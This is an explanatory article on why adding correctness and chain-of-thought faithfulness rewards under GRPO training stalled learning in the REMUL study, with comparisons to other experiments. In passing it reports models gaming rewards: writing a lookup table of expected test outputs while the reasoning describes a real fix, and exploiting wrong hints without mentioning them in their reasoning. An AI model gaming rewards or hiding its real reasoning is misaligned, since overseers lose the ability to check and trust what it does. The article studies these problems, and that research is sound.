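# Why rewarding correct answers and faithful reasoning together can stall reinforcement learning

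## What are correctness and faithfulness rewards, and how does training use them?

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Many current models write out their working before they give a final answer. They split the problem into steps, try an approach, check it, and sometimes abandon it. This working is called the chain of thought. Writing it helps a model with harder problems, and people can read it to learn where an answer came from, though it may not accurately show this. A chain of thought is faithful to the extent that it reflects the process that produced the answer.

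Developers strengthen this kind of reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If a problem has a known right answer, the program can simply compare the model's final answer with it and give 1 or 0. This score is called a correctness reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model whose training rewarded only right answers and a required layout. On the 2024 questions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The DeepSeek team deliberately put no constraint on the reasoning.

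### Why a right answer says little about the reasoning

A model can reach an answer by working through the written steps, or it can settle the answer by computation inside the network and write the steps without relying on them. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) includes a training task that allows the second route. The model receives faulty code and some of the tests that the repaired code must pass, and the reward depends on passing them. The model can earn that reward by writing a lookup table of the expected outputs, even if its chain of thought describes a genuine attempt to find the bug.

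Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model on 40 puzzle-like tasks with a correctness reward and measured how much the probability of its answer depended on the chain of thought. That dependence fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks. They then trained the same model to answer directly, without reasoning. Direct answering did about as well on the tasks where reasoning had ended up mattering least, which suggests that the written steps contributed little to performance on those tasks.

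*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. The 40-task experiment is consistent with them, since dependence on the reasoning increased reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Most of the experiments that matter here use one algorithm, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO drops that network and compares attempts with one another:

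1. Take one prompt and sample a group of rollouts from the current model. A rollout is one complete response, reasoning and answer included. The *DeepSeekMath* team sampled 64 per question, the *DeepSeek-R1* team 16.
2. Score every rollout, so that each has a single number.
3. Subtract the group's mean score.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation.
5. Attach the result to every token of the rollout, and adjust the model so that tokens with a positive value become more likely and tokens with a negative value less likely.

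The number that comes out of step 4 is the advantage. For rollout *i* in a group with rewards *r*:

> advantage of *i* = (*r* of *i* − mean of the group's *r*) / standard deviation of the group's *r*

It measures how much better or worse than its group a rollout scored. Its sign sets the direction of the update and its size sets the strength. (A clipping rule also limits how far one update can go, and many versions penalise drift from a reference model.)

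Suppose the model answers a question four times and gets it right once. The rewards are (1, 0, 0, 0), with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If three are correct and one is wrong, each correct rollout gets about 0.58 and the wrong one gets about −1.73, so the rarer outcome again has the larger advantage in magnitude. Multiplying all four rewards by ten doesn't change the advantages, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor. The advantages depend only on the relative spacing of the rewards within the group.

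If all four rollouts score the same, every difference from the mean is zero and the group gives no signal. The standard deviation is zero too, so implementations such as the one in *AgentMath* (2025) add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantages zero instead of an undefined 0/0. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

Step 5 is crude because it reinforces every token in a rollout that reaches the right answer, including a wrong turn in the middle or a paragraph that had no bearing on the result. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, attribute the difficulty of assigning credit to the reward arriving only once, at the end. With a correctness reward alone, two rollouts with the same answer get the same advantage even if their reasoning differs. To favour one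 chain of thought over the other, the developer has to score the reasoning as well.

### What studies reward under the name of faithfulness

A faithfulness reward is a score meant to measure whether the written reasoning is what leads to the answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) points out that no gold-standard measure exists, because nobody has a ground truth for a model's underlying reasoning. Every score in use is therefore a proxy, and the proxies differ enough that four meanings of faithfulness need separating.

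**Another model can follow the reasoning to the same answer.** *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) bases its training method, REMUL, on this idea. REMUL cuts each chain of thought at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and gives each shortened version, along with the question, to three listeners, which are other models that continue the reasoning to their own answers. The rollout earns a point each time a listener reaches the original model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct, for a maximum of nine.

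This score doesn't measure whether the original model used its own reasoning. If the model settles on an answer at once and then writes a clear argument for it, every listener may follow the argument, giving the rollout full marks. The listeners also see the question, so when it is easy they can agree on the answer whatever the chain of thought contains. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes REMUL's reward as mainly a measure of sufficiency (whether the text contains enough to reach the answer), not of causation.

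Some faithfulness scores measure whether **changing the reasoning changes the answer**, which tests directly whether the reasoning causes the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues cut off the chain of thought after each token, measure how far the probability of the model's answer moves from its value under the full text, and average these differences. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) proposes a coarser version that removes a random step, then rewards the model if its answer changes and penalises it if the answer stays the same.

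Cutting or corrupting text also removes information, so a changed answer may show only that the model is sensitive to the damage. When Yu, Chen and colleagues used scores based on such edits as rewards, the chains of thought became less informative, with less exploration and self-correction. For their own reward, they shuffle the steps but leave the content of each one intact. This can also miss when an answer depends on the reasoning, since shuffling would do little to a chain of thought made up of independent facts, even if the answer depended on every one of them.

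*Why2Speak* (2026) tested a reward of this type and found that it failed to improve faithfulness. The paper describes another loophole as a likely explanation. A model can raise its score by learning to depend on the presence of a block of reasoning, whatever the block contains. Even a sound causal score doesn't measure readability, since vague reasoning that omits key steps can still lead the model to its answer.

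**The conclusion of the reasoning matches the stated answer.** In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) study models that answer questions about images. A judge model reads each chain of thought and checks whether its conclusion matches the model's answer. When the researchers planted a misleading opening in the reasoning, some models argued for one option and then gave a different, correct answer. The check catches this mismatch, but a neat justification written after the fact passes easily. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their measure as weaker than a test of the model's internal decision process.

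**The evidence supports each step.** This meaning suits tasks where the model works from documents or records. *GRACE* (2026) trains a separate model to score whether each reasoning step stays true to the supplied context, and adds that score to the task reward. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) scores medical reasoning by whether the observations that the model retrieves and cites support its claims. It caps retrieval because a model could otherwise cite so many observations per claim that one of them would trivially support it. Even when the model doesn't game the score, the well-supported steps may not have influenced its answer.

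So a chain of thought can do well on one of these scores and badly on another. Results presented as being about "faithfulness rewards" in general are nearly always about just one of these scores.

### Three ways to test the outcome

A model can score higher on a training reward without becoming more faithful, so researchers prefer to test its faithfulness afterwards with measures they didn't use in training. Sivakumaran and colleagues use three such measures.

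The hint test compares a model's answer to a plain question with its answer to the same question plus a hint. If the answer changes, researchers check whether the chain of thought attributes the change to the hint. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used the same types of hint on 12 models with publicly available weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

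Part of that spread may come from differences in checking. Young also reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Sivakumaran and colleagues use a single kind of hint, a user's suggested answer, and detect mentions by searching for listed words. Only questions where the answer changed count toward the score, so two models with different training can be scored on different questions.

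The other two measures come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In the truncation test, they cut the chain of thought after each sentence, from no text to the whole text, and made the model answer each time. If the model already gives its final answer with most of the reasoning missing, the missing reasoning probably came after the decision.

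To get one number out of this, plot how often the model answers correctly (or gives its original answer) against the share of the reasoning it has seen. *CASE* (2026) gives the definition compactly: the area over the curve, or AOC, is 1 minus the area under it, with both axes running from 0 to 1. Take three invented models and score their accuracy:

| Share of reasoning shown | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | AOC |
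|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Model C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

For model A, the average heights of the five strips under the curve are 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.80. Their mean is 0.50, so the area over the curve (AOC) is also 0.50. Models A and B are equally accurate in the end, but A relies on its reasoning and B hardly does, and the AOC correctly distinguishes them.

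Model C has the highest AOC of the three because its accuracy is low, even though its reasoning makes no difference to that accuracy. Lanham and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring agreement with the model's own original answer, so a model that never changes its answer gets zero, whether it is right or wrong. On this measure, their 175-billion-parameter model scored 0.44 on algebra word problems and 0.02 on easy science questions. Sivakumaran and colleagues instead describe scoring accuracy, at steps of 20%.

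The published figures do not quite fit the plain accuracy version. The untrained Qwen3-14B model answers 31.3% of the BIG-Bench Extra Hard reasoning questions correctly and has an AOC of 0.58 on them. Under the plain accuracy version, that AOC would mean the model averages 42% accuracy when its reasoning is cut off, which is better than with the full text. Perhaps the calculation includes some normalisation, or cutting the text short helps on these questions. Either way, a difference in AOC between two models should be interpreted carefully if they also differ in accuracy.

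The inserted-mistake test changes the content of the reasoning rather than its length. Lanham and colleagues had a second model write a faulty version of one sentence, then had the original model continue from it. In their example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. The faulty sentence changed 24% to 20%, which led the model to 6%. Since 6% was not among the options, the model chose 4.67%, even though 7.2% was an option. The mistake had changed the answer, so the model was probably not ignoring its reasoning. The AOC works as before, with the position of the mistake on the horizontal axis, and a high value means that mistakes tend to change the answer. A model that openly corrects the error and reaches the right answer gets a low value, which seems unfair.

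Lanham and colleagues never meant any one test to be conclusive. Each rules out one way of being unfaithful.

### Why developers want both, and why they start by adding

Sivakumaran and colleagues point to medicine, law and scientific research, where people need a correct answer and a true account of how the model reached it. They may be unable to audit a correct answer if the stated reasoning is unfaithful, and a faithful account may only show them how the model reached a wrong answer.

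Faithfulness also matters for safety, because developers want to check chains of thought for signs of cheating, and they can do so only if the model writes down what it is doing. When Anthropic trained models in settings that rewarded following a wrong hint, the models learned to exploit the hint in over 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

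GRPO takes one number per rollout, so a developer with two goals has to combine them into one score. A joint reward combines a correctness reward and a faithfulness reward into a single training score, most simply by adding them. There was good precedent for adding, though with other rewards. The *DeepSeek-R1* team summed its correctness and layout scores with equal weight. It later added a third score for keeping the reasoning in one language, accepting slightly worse performance in return for more readable text. Adding rewards requires no new algorithm or second round of training. The REMUL researchers tried adding correctness and faithfulness rewards early on, but the correctness part hardly rose.

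## What happened when the two rewards were added together?

Sivakumaran and colleagues trained the same starting model several times, changing only the reward. One run rewarded correct answers, another rewarded reasoning that listeners could follow, and a third used the sum of the two rewards. They did this with two models of about the same size, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Because each reward also had its own run, a bad result in the joint run can't simply mean that one of the rewards never worked.

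### How the training worked

The training set held 1,250 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The researchers picked five tasks where writing out the reasoning reliably helps, such as ordering five objects from a list of clues or tracking objects as people swap them. The model wrote five rollouts for each question. The three listeners that continued its shortened chains of thought were Qwen3-14B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Ministral 3 14B Reasoning, and one of them was always the model that training had started from.

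The researchers call their faithfulness reward the matching reward. As a formula, the score over the nine continuations is:

> matching reward = sum, over 3 listeners and 3 cuts, of (1 if the listener's answer equals the model's answer, otherwise 0)

The joint reward, under the name "balanced", adds a term for being right:

> balanced reward = matching reward + λ × (1 if the model's answer equals the known right answer, otherwise 0)

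The weight λ equals the number of listeners, which is 3 here. GRPO turned the summed rewards into advantages within each group of five rollouts. With batches of 64 questions and three passes through the data, each run has about 59 updates. Runs this short may be partly due to the compute the listeners need, since a single run with the matching reward requires roughly 169,000 continuations.

The researchers tested the trained models on four benchmarks from outside the training set. BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) is a harder successor to the training tasks. ZebraLogicBench contains logic-grid puzzles, and MuSR contains murder mysteries. In FOLIO, the model must decide whether a conclusion follows from given premises.

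### What the reward curves show

Sivakumaran and colleagues plotted the two rewards separately as they trained Qwen3-14B. Each reward rose when the model was trained on it alone. When the model was trained on both, the faithfulness reward rose more slowly than in the faithfulness-only run, and the correctness reward stagnated. They write that adding the rewards "seems to cancel them out", so the model learns little.

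When the two rewards were added together, only correctness stalled, while faithfulness kept improving more slowly. The curves show interference, meaning that adding one reward slows or reverses learning on another, and the effect was larger for correctness. They don't show that the two rewards ranked the rollouts in opposite orders, which strict cancellation would require.

The correctness-only run used the same questions for the same number of passes, and its reward went up. So the joint run's flat curve can't be explained by questions that were already too easy to learn from, or by a run too short for correctness to improve at all. It's unknown whether the joint run would have improved with more training, because a flat line over 59 updates could be a permanent stall or the start of a slow climb. These curves also come from one model.

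### How the trained models did on new questions

Accuracy, in percent:

| Model and benchmark | Untrained | Correctness only | Faithfulness only | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-14B** | | | | |
| BBEH (120 questions) | 31.3 | 34.5 | 28.4 | 28.9 |
| ZebraLogicBench (3,259) | 32.6 | 38.3 | 28.9 | 33.5 |
| MuSR (250) | 65.8 | 65.4 | 60.5 | 62.2 |
| FOLIO (202) | 75.3 | 77.8 | 74.5 | 74.5 |
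| Average of the four | 51.3 | 54.0 | 48.1 | 49.8 |
| **Phi-4-reasoning-plus** | | | | |
| BBEH | 26.6 | 29.1 | 23.5 | 25.8 |
| ZebraLogicBench | 27.4 | 32.3 | 26.3 | 26.4 |
| MuSR | 72.3 | 73.9 | 67.0 | 69.1 |
| FOLIO | 79.8 | 83.0 | 80.4 | 81.2 |
| Average of the four | 51.5 | 54.6 | 49.3 | 50.6 |

Hint attribution, the percentage of changed answers for which the chain of thought mentions the hint:

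| Model and benchmark | Untrained | Correctness only | Faithfulness only | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-14B** | | | | |
| BBEH | 56.7 | 53.8 | 61.8 | 52.4 |
| ZebraLogicBench | 67.3 | 65.7 | 70.6 | 66.3 |
| MuSR | 76.4 | 72.8 | 80.1 | 74.5 |
| FOLIO | 63.0 | 62.1 | 67.1 | 61.5 |
| Average of the four | 65.9 | 63.6 | 69.9 | 63.7 |
| **Phi-4-reasoning-plus** | | | | |
| BBEH | 45.2 | 44.1 | 49.8 | 44.7 |
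| ZebraLogicBench | 61.6 | 61.7 | 65.0 | 63.1 |
| MuSR | 65.1 | 62.0 | 68.2 | 63.5 |
| FOLIO | 54.8 | 53.5 | 58.4 | 54.0 |
| Average of the four | 56.7 | 55.3 | 60.4 | 56.3 |

Rewarding correctness alone raised average accuracy by about three points in both models but lowered hint attribution by one or two points. Rewarding faithfulness alone raised hint attribution by about four points but lowered accuracy by two or three points.

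Given those side effects, the joint run could not be expected to achieve both gains in full, but it also did worse than an even compromise. For Qwen3-14B, the midpoint between the two single-reward runs is about 51% accuracy and 67% hint attribution. The balanced model got 49.8% and 63.7%. It lost about 70% of the accuracy gap between the correctness-only and faithfulness-only models, yet its hint attribution was practically the same as the correctness-only model's. The Phi model had a slightly better trade-off, losing about three quarters of the accuracy gap and gaining a fifth of the hint-attribution gap.

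The balanced models also often scored below the untrained ones. Accuracy fell on six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, hint attribution fell on seven, and both fell on five.

The researchers tested Qwen3-14B further with truncation and inserted mistakes, where a higher area over the curve (AOC) should mean more reliance on the reasoning. A judge model, GPT-OSS 20B, also rated how easy each chain of thought was to read. These are averages over the four benchmarks:

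| Measure | Untrained | Correctness only | Faithfulness only | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation AOC | 0.429 | 0.389 | 0.483 | 0.428 |
| Inserted-mistake AOC | 0.697 | 0.680 | 0.739 | 0.697 |
| Readability | 93.2 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 93.2 |

On the two AOC tests, the balanced model scores almost the same as the model before training. The largest gap on any benchmark is 0.015, for truncation on FOLIO, and it favours the balanced model. The single-reward runs had moved these scores in opposite directions.

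The matching part of the reward rose during joint training, but none of the held-out measures of the reasoning improved noticeably. Perhaps the rise was too small to matter or was specific to the five training tasks.

### Which differences are large enough to trust

The more dramatic finding, that the balanced model fell below the untrained model, is weak. On BBEH, Qwen3-14B dropped by 2.4 points, or about three of the 120 questions. By the usual formula for sampling error, two equally good models would typically differ by around six points on a test of this size. The printed accuracies don't correspond to whole numbers of questions (31.3% of 120 is 37.6), so they may be averages over several passes or subtasks, which would already have removed some of the noise. MuSR and FOLIO are not much bigger, and the same formula gives a typical difference of about four points on each, which is more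 than any drop in the balanced models' scores there.

ZebraLogicBench is the exception. It has 3,259 questions, so the typical chance difference shrinks to a little over one point. The correctness-only Qwen3 model beat the balanced one by 4.8 points, or about 156 questions, and the correctness-only Phi model beat its balanced counterpart by 5.9 points. But the balanced models scored about the same as the untrained ones, with Qwen3 0.9 points ahead and Phi 1.0 points behind.

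The four-benchmark averages hide this because they give 120 BBEH questions the same weight as 3,259 logic puzzles. If every question counts equally, the accuracies for Qwen3-14B are:

- 37.0% untrained
- 42.0% with the correctness reward only
- 33.4% with the faithfulness reward only
- 37.4% with the balanced reward

With pooled counting, the combined-reward run no longer falls below the untrained model, but it still clearly gains far less than the correctness-only run. Pooled counting mostly measures performance on logic puzzles, so it isn't obviously the better summary. Even so, the drop below the untrained model shouldn't carry much weight, because it depends on how one averages the results.

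Hint attribution shows a similar pattern. Across all changed answers, the rate is 67.4% for the untrained Qwen3 model, 71.0% after faithfulness-only training and 66.2% after balanced training. The gap between the two trained models is nearly three times the typical chance difference, while the gap between the balanced and untrained models is within that range. Balanced training therefore lost the gains each reward could achieve alone, but there is little reason to think it made the model worse than no training.

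Sampling error covers only the choice of test questions. Reinforcement learning is also random, because the model learns from whichever rollouts it happens to produce, so a second run with the same settings can give different scores. Sivakumaran and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds. Another paper, *SD-Search* (2026), retrained a small model five times to answer questions with a search engine. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 to 2.8 points on a test of 125 questions, but only 0.6 to 1.0 points on tests with more than 3,000. If REMUL's runs vary by similar amounts, which is a guess based on a different task and a smaller model, the ZebraLogicBench gaps hold up and the BBEH gaps remain doubtful.

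Even after training ends, a model's score varies between evaluation runs because it samples new answers each time. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 runs for each of nine models on mathematics benchmarks, the smallest of which has 30 questions. REMUL's tests all have more than 30 questions, so this noise should be smaller there.

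*Why2Speak* gives the most relevant warning about relying on single runs, because it concerns a faithfulness reward. It trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a conversation, three times with a correctness reward and three times with a faithfulness bonus added. It then tested how much the decision depended on the content of the reasoning by measuring how much better half of the real reasoning preserved the decision than meaningless filler did. The correctness-only runs scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the runs with the bonus scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. With only one run of each kind, the bonus could have appeared to raise dependence on the reasoning by 0.18 or to lower it by 0.05. REMUL reports one run of each kind per model. The agreement between its Qwen3 and Phi results is some protection against a fluke, but it covers only two models.

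### What hint attribution counts

Of the held-out measures, hint attribution makes the joint run look worst, and it is also the shakiest.

In REMUL's printed prompt, the hint comes from a user who suggests the *right* answer and asks what the model thinks. A model that first got the question wrong may look again and reach the suggested answer through sound reasoning. It would then have little influence from the hint to report, but the test still penalizes it if it doesn't mention the hint.

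The numbers of changed answers are also strange. On MuSR, the untrained Qwen3 model got about 86 of 250 questions wrong, yet it changed its answer on 144 when the hint appeared. So at least about 58 of the changes were from a right answer, even though the hint supposedly pointed to that answer. FOLIO has the same problem, with about 50 wrong answers and 100 changes. Ordinary variation between two samples could produce some of these changes, or the hints in the actual test may not always have matched the printed prompt. If the hint didn't cause a change, a chain of thought can be faithful without crediting the hint.

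Because the score is a percentage of changed answers, it can also move without any change in how often the model mentions the hint. On BBEH the counts for Qwen3-14B are:

| Reward | Answers changed | Hint mentioned | Hint attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60 | 34 | 56.7% |
| Correctness only | 65 | 35 | 53.8% |
| Faithfulness only | 55 | 34 | 61.8% |
| Balanced | 63 | 33 | 52.4% |

The number of mentions barely changes, so the 9.4-point gap between the faithfulness-only and balanced models comes almost entirely from the balanced model changing its answer on eight more questions.

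The program looks for phrases such as "You said", "I agree" or simply "Hint". This can overstate faithfulness because, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out, a model may repeat a hint while reasoning independently, or bring it up in order to reject it. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared scoring methods on this type of hint, using 2,034 cases in which a model had switched to a user's suggested answer. Phrase matching counted 96.8% of them as acknowledging the hint, while a judge model that looked for the hint as an actual reason for the answer accepted 53.9%. The choice of method also changed how the models ranked. Across all hint types, Qwen3.5-27B came first of twelve when the method combined phrase matching with a panel of judge models, and seventh with the stricter judge. Young used hints that pointed to wrong answers,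 so the percentages don't carry over directly to REMUL. Still, if the scoring method can change rankings this much, differences of one or two points between training runs mean very little.

REMUL's results show that a model can score higher on hint attribution without relying more on its reasoning. When the researchers trained another Qwen3 model directly for hint attribution, its average score rose to 78.4%, but its truncation AOC fell to 0.389 and its inserted-mistake AOC to 0.672, both below the untrained model's. The model had learned to mention hints but, if anything, depended less on what it wrote.

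The two AOC tests are therefore better evidence that joint training lost the faithfulness gain. But the faithfulness-only model was less accurate, which can raise the AOC and may explain part of its lead over the balanced model.

### Was the "balanced" reward balanced?

Sivakumaran and colleagues describe the joint run as rewarding correctness and faithfulness equally, but in the printed formulas the matching term ranges from 0 to 9, while the correctness term is either 0 or 3.

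Suppose one rollout has a wrong answer that all nine continuations reproduce, and another has the right answer but only five continuations agree. The wrong one scores 9 and the right one scores 5 + 3 = 8, so the update favours the wrong answer. Correctness could plausibly stagnate under a reward like that.

The code may have divided the matching term by the number of cuts, giving it a range of 0 to 3. That would explain both the choice of λ and the word "equally". The wrong rollout would then score 3 and the right one about 4.7. No wrong answer could outrank a right one under this version, since a wrong answer would score at most 3 and a right one at least 3. A diagram of the method shows a consensus reward of 1/3, which suggests another scale, in which the matching term ranges from 0 to 1 and correctness has more weight.

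This follows from the formulas by arithmetic, and no experiment has compared the versions. If training used the printed formula, the stall may have happened simply because the correctness reward was too small. If the two terms had equal ranges, the stall is harder to explain, because right answers would always have scored at least as high as wrong ones.

The researchers suggest that the relative scaling of the rewards matters, but they base this on a slight worsening in calibration (how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy). The average error was 0.227 for the balanced model and 0.225 for the untrained one. They reported the joint run at a single weight, then moved correctness into a separate training stage instead of trying other weights.

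## Do other experiments show the same stall?

Other experiments mostly do not show the same stall. Three other groups have trained a model with correctness and faithfulness rewards together, and the same model with a correctness reward alone. In each case, the joint run finished about as accurate as the correctness-only run, or slightly more accurate, and its reasoning scored better. However, none of these groups used REMUL's reward. They also didn't train a model on the faithfulness reward alone, so their experiments can test whether correctness stagnates, as it did when Sivakumaran and colleagues rewarded both, but not whether faithfulness also improves more slowly.

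### The closest comparison

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found that a correctness reward often leaves the answer independent of the reasoning, then tried to fix this with a second reward. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with no earlier reinforcement learning on reasoning, and tested two additions in separate runs.

One was causal importance, the truncation score from their earlier measurements. To save computation, they cut the text at every tenth of its length instead of after every token.

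The other was sufficiency. They delete the answer from the chain of thought and show the rest to a verifier, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The rollout earns 1 if the verifier gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. This is the nearest thing to REMUL's listeners in another experiment, although REMUL's listeners always see the question and have to finish a shortened text. The joint rewards are plain sums:

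> correctness + α × sufficiency
>
> correctness + β × causal importance

Of the weights the researchers tried, 1.0 worked best for both reasoning measures. Final accuracy matched that of correctness-only training, and both measures ended higher. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other too, so the improvement wasn't limited to the score used in training. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when the researchers removed paraphrases of the question and rescored the text.

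The results from early in training look more like REMUL's. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues repeated the causal-importance run with three more random seeds at a weight of 0.8. Final accuracy again stayed close to that of the correctness-only run, but the correctness-only run improved faster at first and was ahead at step 30. The faithfulness reward therefore interfered with accuracy gains, but only mildly and temporarily.

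On tasks where the starting model almost always failed, neither addition to the reward reliably improved accuracy, because neither contains any information about how to solve the task. The researchers ran no extra seeds for sufficiency because the verifier calls cost too much.

### Rewards for staying true to the evidence

In the other two experiments, reasoning counts as faithful when documents support it. *GRACE* trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on questions that can be answered from the supplied text. Some are logic problems from exams, and others require facts from several passages. The correctness reward is the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, scored from 0 to 1. The joint reward adds, with equal weight, the fraction of reasoning steps that a separate model labels as supported.

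Training the 1.7-billion-parameter model on correctness alone lowered its share of supported steps from 67.7% to 63.6%, while training with the joint reward raised it to 74.6%. The joint reward also led to higher accuracy than correctness alone, at 56.0 versus 53.5 on the logic problems and 40.1 versus 39.1 on the multi-passage questions. The 4B and 8B models also scored 0.4 to 3.3 points higher with the joint reward on both kinds of question.

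The training curves for the 4B model show no early interference. Both runs gained correctness at the same pace for about 400 steps, then the correctness-only run levelled off at 0.62 to 0.64 while the joint run reached 0.65 to 0.66. *GRACE* attributes the late gain to feedback on individual steps, but GRPO receives the reward as one number per rollout, which suggests a simpler mechanism. Once all the rollouts for a question get the same answer score, correctness gives no signal, but the share of supported steps can still rank them. This follows from the advantage formula, and no experiment in *GRACE* isolates this effect.

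The faithfulness gains should be discounted somewhat, because one of the two judges that scored the trained models, Qwen3.5-27B, had also helped label data for the checking model. The trained models may partly have learned to produce reasoning that this judge scores highly, though this wouldn't affect the accuracy gains.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, worked with a search agent, a model that alternates between writing a thought, sending a query to a search engine and reading the results. Their method, VERITAS, rewards two things besides an exactly right answer:

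- whether the thought after a search makes proper use of what the search returned, with a weight of 0.05
- whether the final answer appears in the last thought, with a weight of 0.02

The experiment started from Qwen2.5-7B, used PPO instead of GRPO, and gave the correct-answer reward a weight of 1.0. With only the evidence-use reward added, average accuracy over seven question sets rose from 43.1% to 44.7%, and evidence use rose from 60.8% to 69.7%. Three repeated runs gave accuracies of 44.2%, 44.6% and 44.5%. Adding both rewards gave 44.5% accuracy and 69.3% evidence use.

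In these runs, Zhou and colleagues trained the model on correctness alone for one pass through the data, then raised the faithfulness weights to full size over the next half pass. They adopted this schedule because early runs without it had lost a little accuracy. They suspect that rewarding faithfulness early narrows the range of strategies the model tries.

Immediate joint training did better in their published comparison than that account implies. Without the schedule, the model reached 43.3% accuracy, matching correctness-only training, and 76.6% evidence use, by far the highest. Adding the schedule raised accuracy by 1.4 points but lowered evidence use by 6.9 points. The average accuracy hides some variation between question sets. Without the schedule, accuracy rose from 38.1% to 42.9% on one multi-step set and fell from 20.1% to 17.4% on another.

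As in *GRACE*, the faithfulness score is close to the training signal, because Zhou and colleagues used the same small reward model for training and for most of the later evaluation. They also measured how often each search follows from the thought before it, which they never rewarded, and it barely changed (84.6% before training, 84.2% after). However, training on evidence use alone raised the share of answers that appear in the last thought from 80.8% to 86.9%, even though this was not directly rewarded.

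One of their baselines shows that adding a reward can cause problems that accuracy doesn't reveal. This version of the agent, which had an extra reward for correct layout, was as accurate as the plain one, but its evidence use was only 36.3%, and the answer appeared in its last thought just 15.0% of the time. The model had learned to start another search without discussing the results, often until it ran out of turns.

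In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also rewarded correctness and faithfulness together. They summed rewards for layout, citing the right documents, answering correctly and passing a judge model's checks on the reasoning. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that draw on several passages, training raised their 7B model's correctness from 35.8% to 53.1% and its faithfulness from 58.5% to 83.9%. Correctness did not stall, but a comparison with the untrained model can't show whether rewarding correctness alone would have raised it further.

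The same recipe failed on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, which answered 6.0% of another question set correctly before training and 1.4% after. Supervised training on worked examples also lowered that model's score, to 2.8%. The recipe more likely failed because the model was too small for the demanding output format than because the rewards clashed.

### Neighbouring rewards

Two more studies look relevant from their descriptions but reward something else.

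Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to grade answers written by other models. For each sentence, the grader decides whether the documents support it and then whether it is true. Their joint reward gives correctness twice the weight of faithfulness. "Faithfulness" here means correctly judging whether the documents support another model's sentence, so it doesn't concern the grader's own reasoning.

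Correctness-only training made the grader worse than its supervised starting point on both main measures. The 2:1 mix beat the starting point on one of them, picking out the worst answer to a query. Only a version with an extra reward for catching false sentences improved both, and the gains were very small: for picking out the worst answer, the gain was about one query in 214. Since 87% of the sentences in the data are true, a grader can do well by calling nearly everything true, and the extra reward counteracts this. The correctness-only run did no better than the 2:1 mix, so a joint run like REMUL's can disappoint for reasons unrelated to any conflict between its rewards.

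Ma and colleagues also ran an experiment with the same design as REMUL's, using a different pair of rewards. They trained a model to answer questions with a reward for correctness, a reward for usefulness, or both. On 94 difficult queries, the numbers of fully correct answers were:

- 48 before training
- 50 with the correctness reward
- 53 with the usefulness reward
- 59 with both

Training with both rewards also improved usefulness the most. The test is small, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but it shows no sign of a stall. The usefulness reward alone slightly raised correctness, whereas REMUL's faithfulness reward alone lowered it.

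Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, reward the shape of the reasoning. They divide a chain of thought into steps, group similar steps into kinds, such as calculation or checking, and draw a link whenever one kind follows another. The score is

> structure reward = C / 2 + 1 / (1 + L)

where C measures how tightly neighbouring kinds of step link to one another and L is the average number of links between two kinds. The right answer plays no part in it. Qwen3-4B averaged 64.5% on four mathematics benchmarks before training, 71.7% after GRPO with a correctness reward and 72.2% after GRPO with the structure reward alone. With PPO the two rewards again practically tied, at 70.2% and 70.4%.

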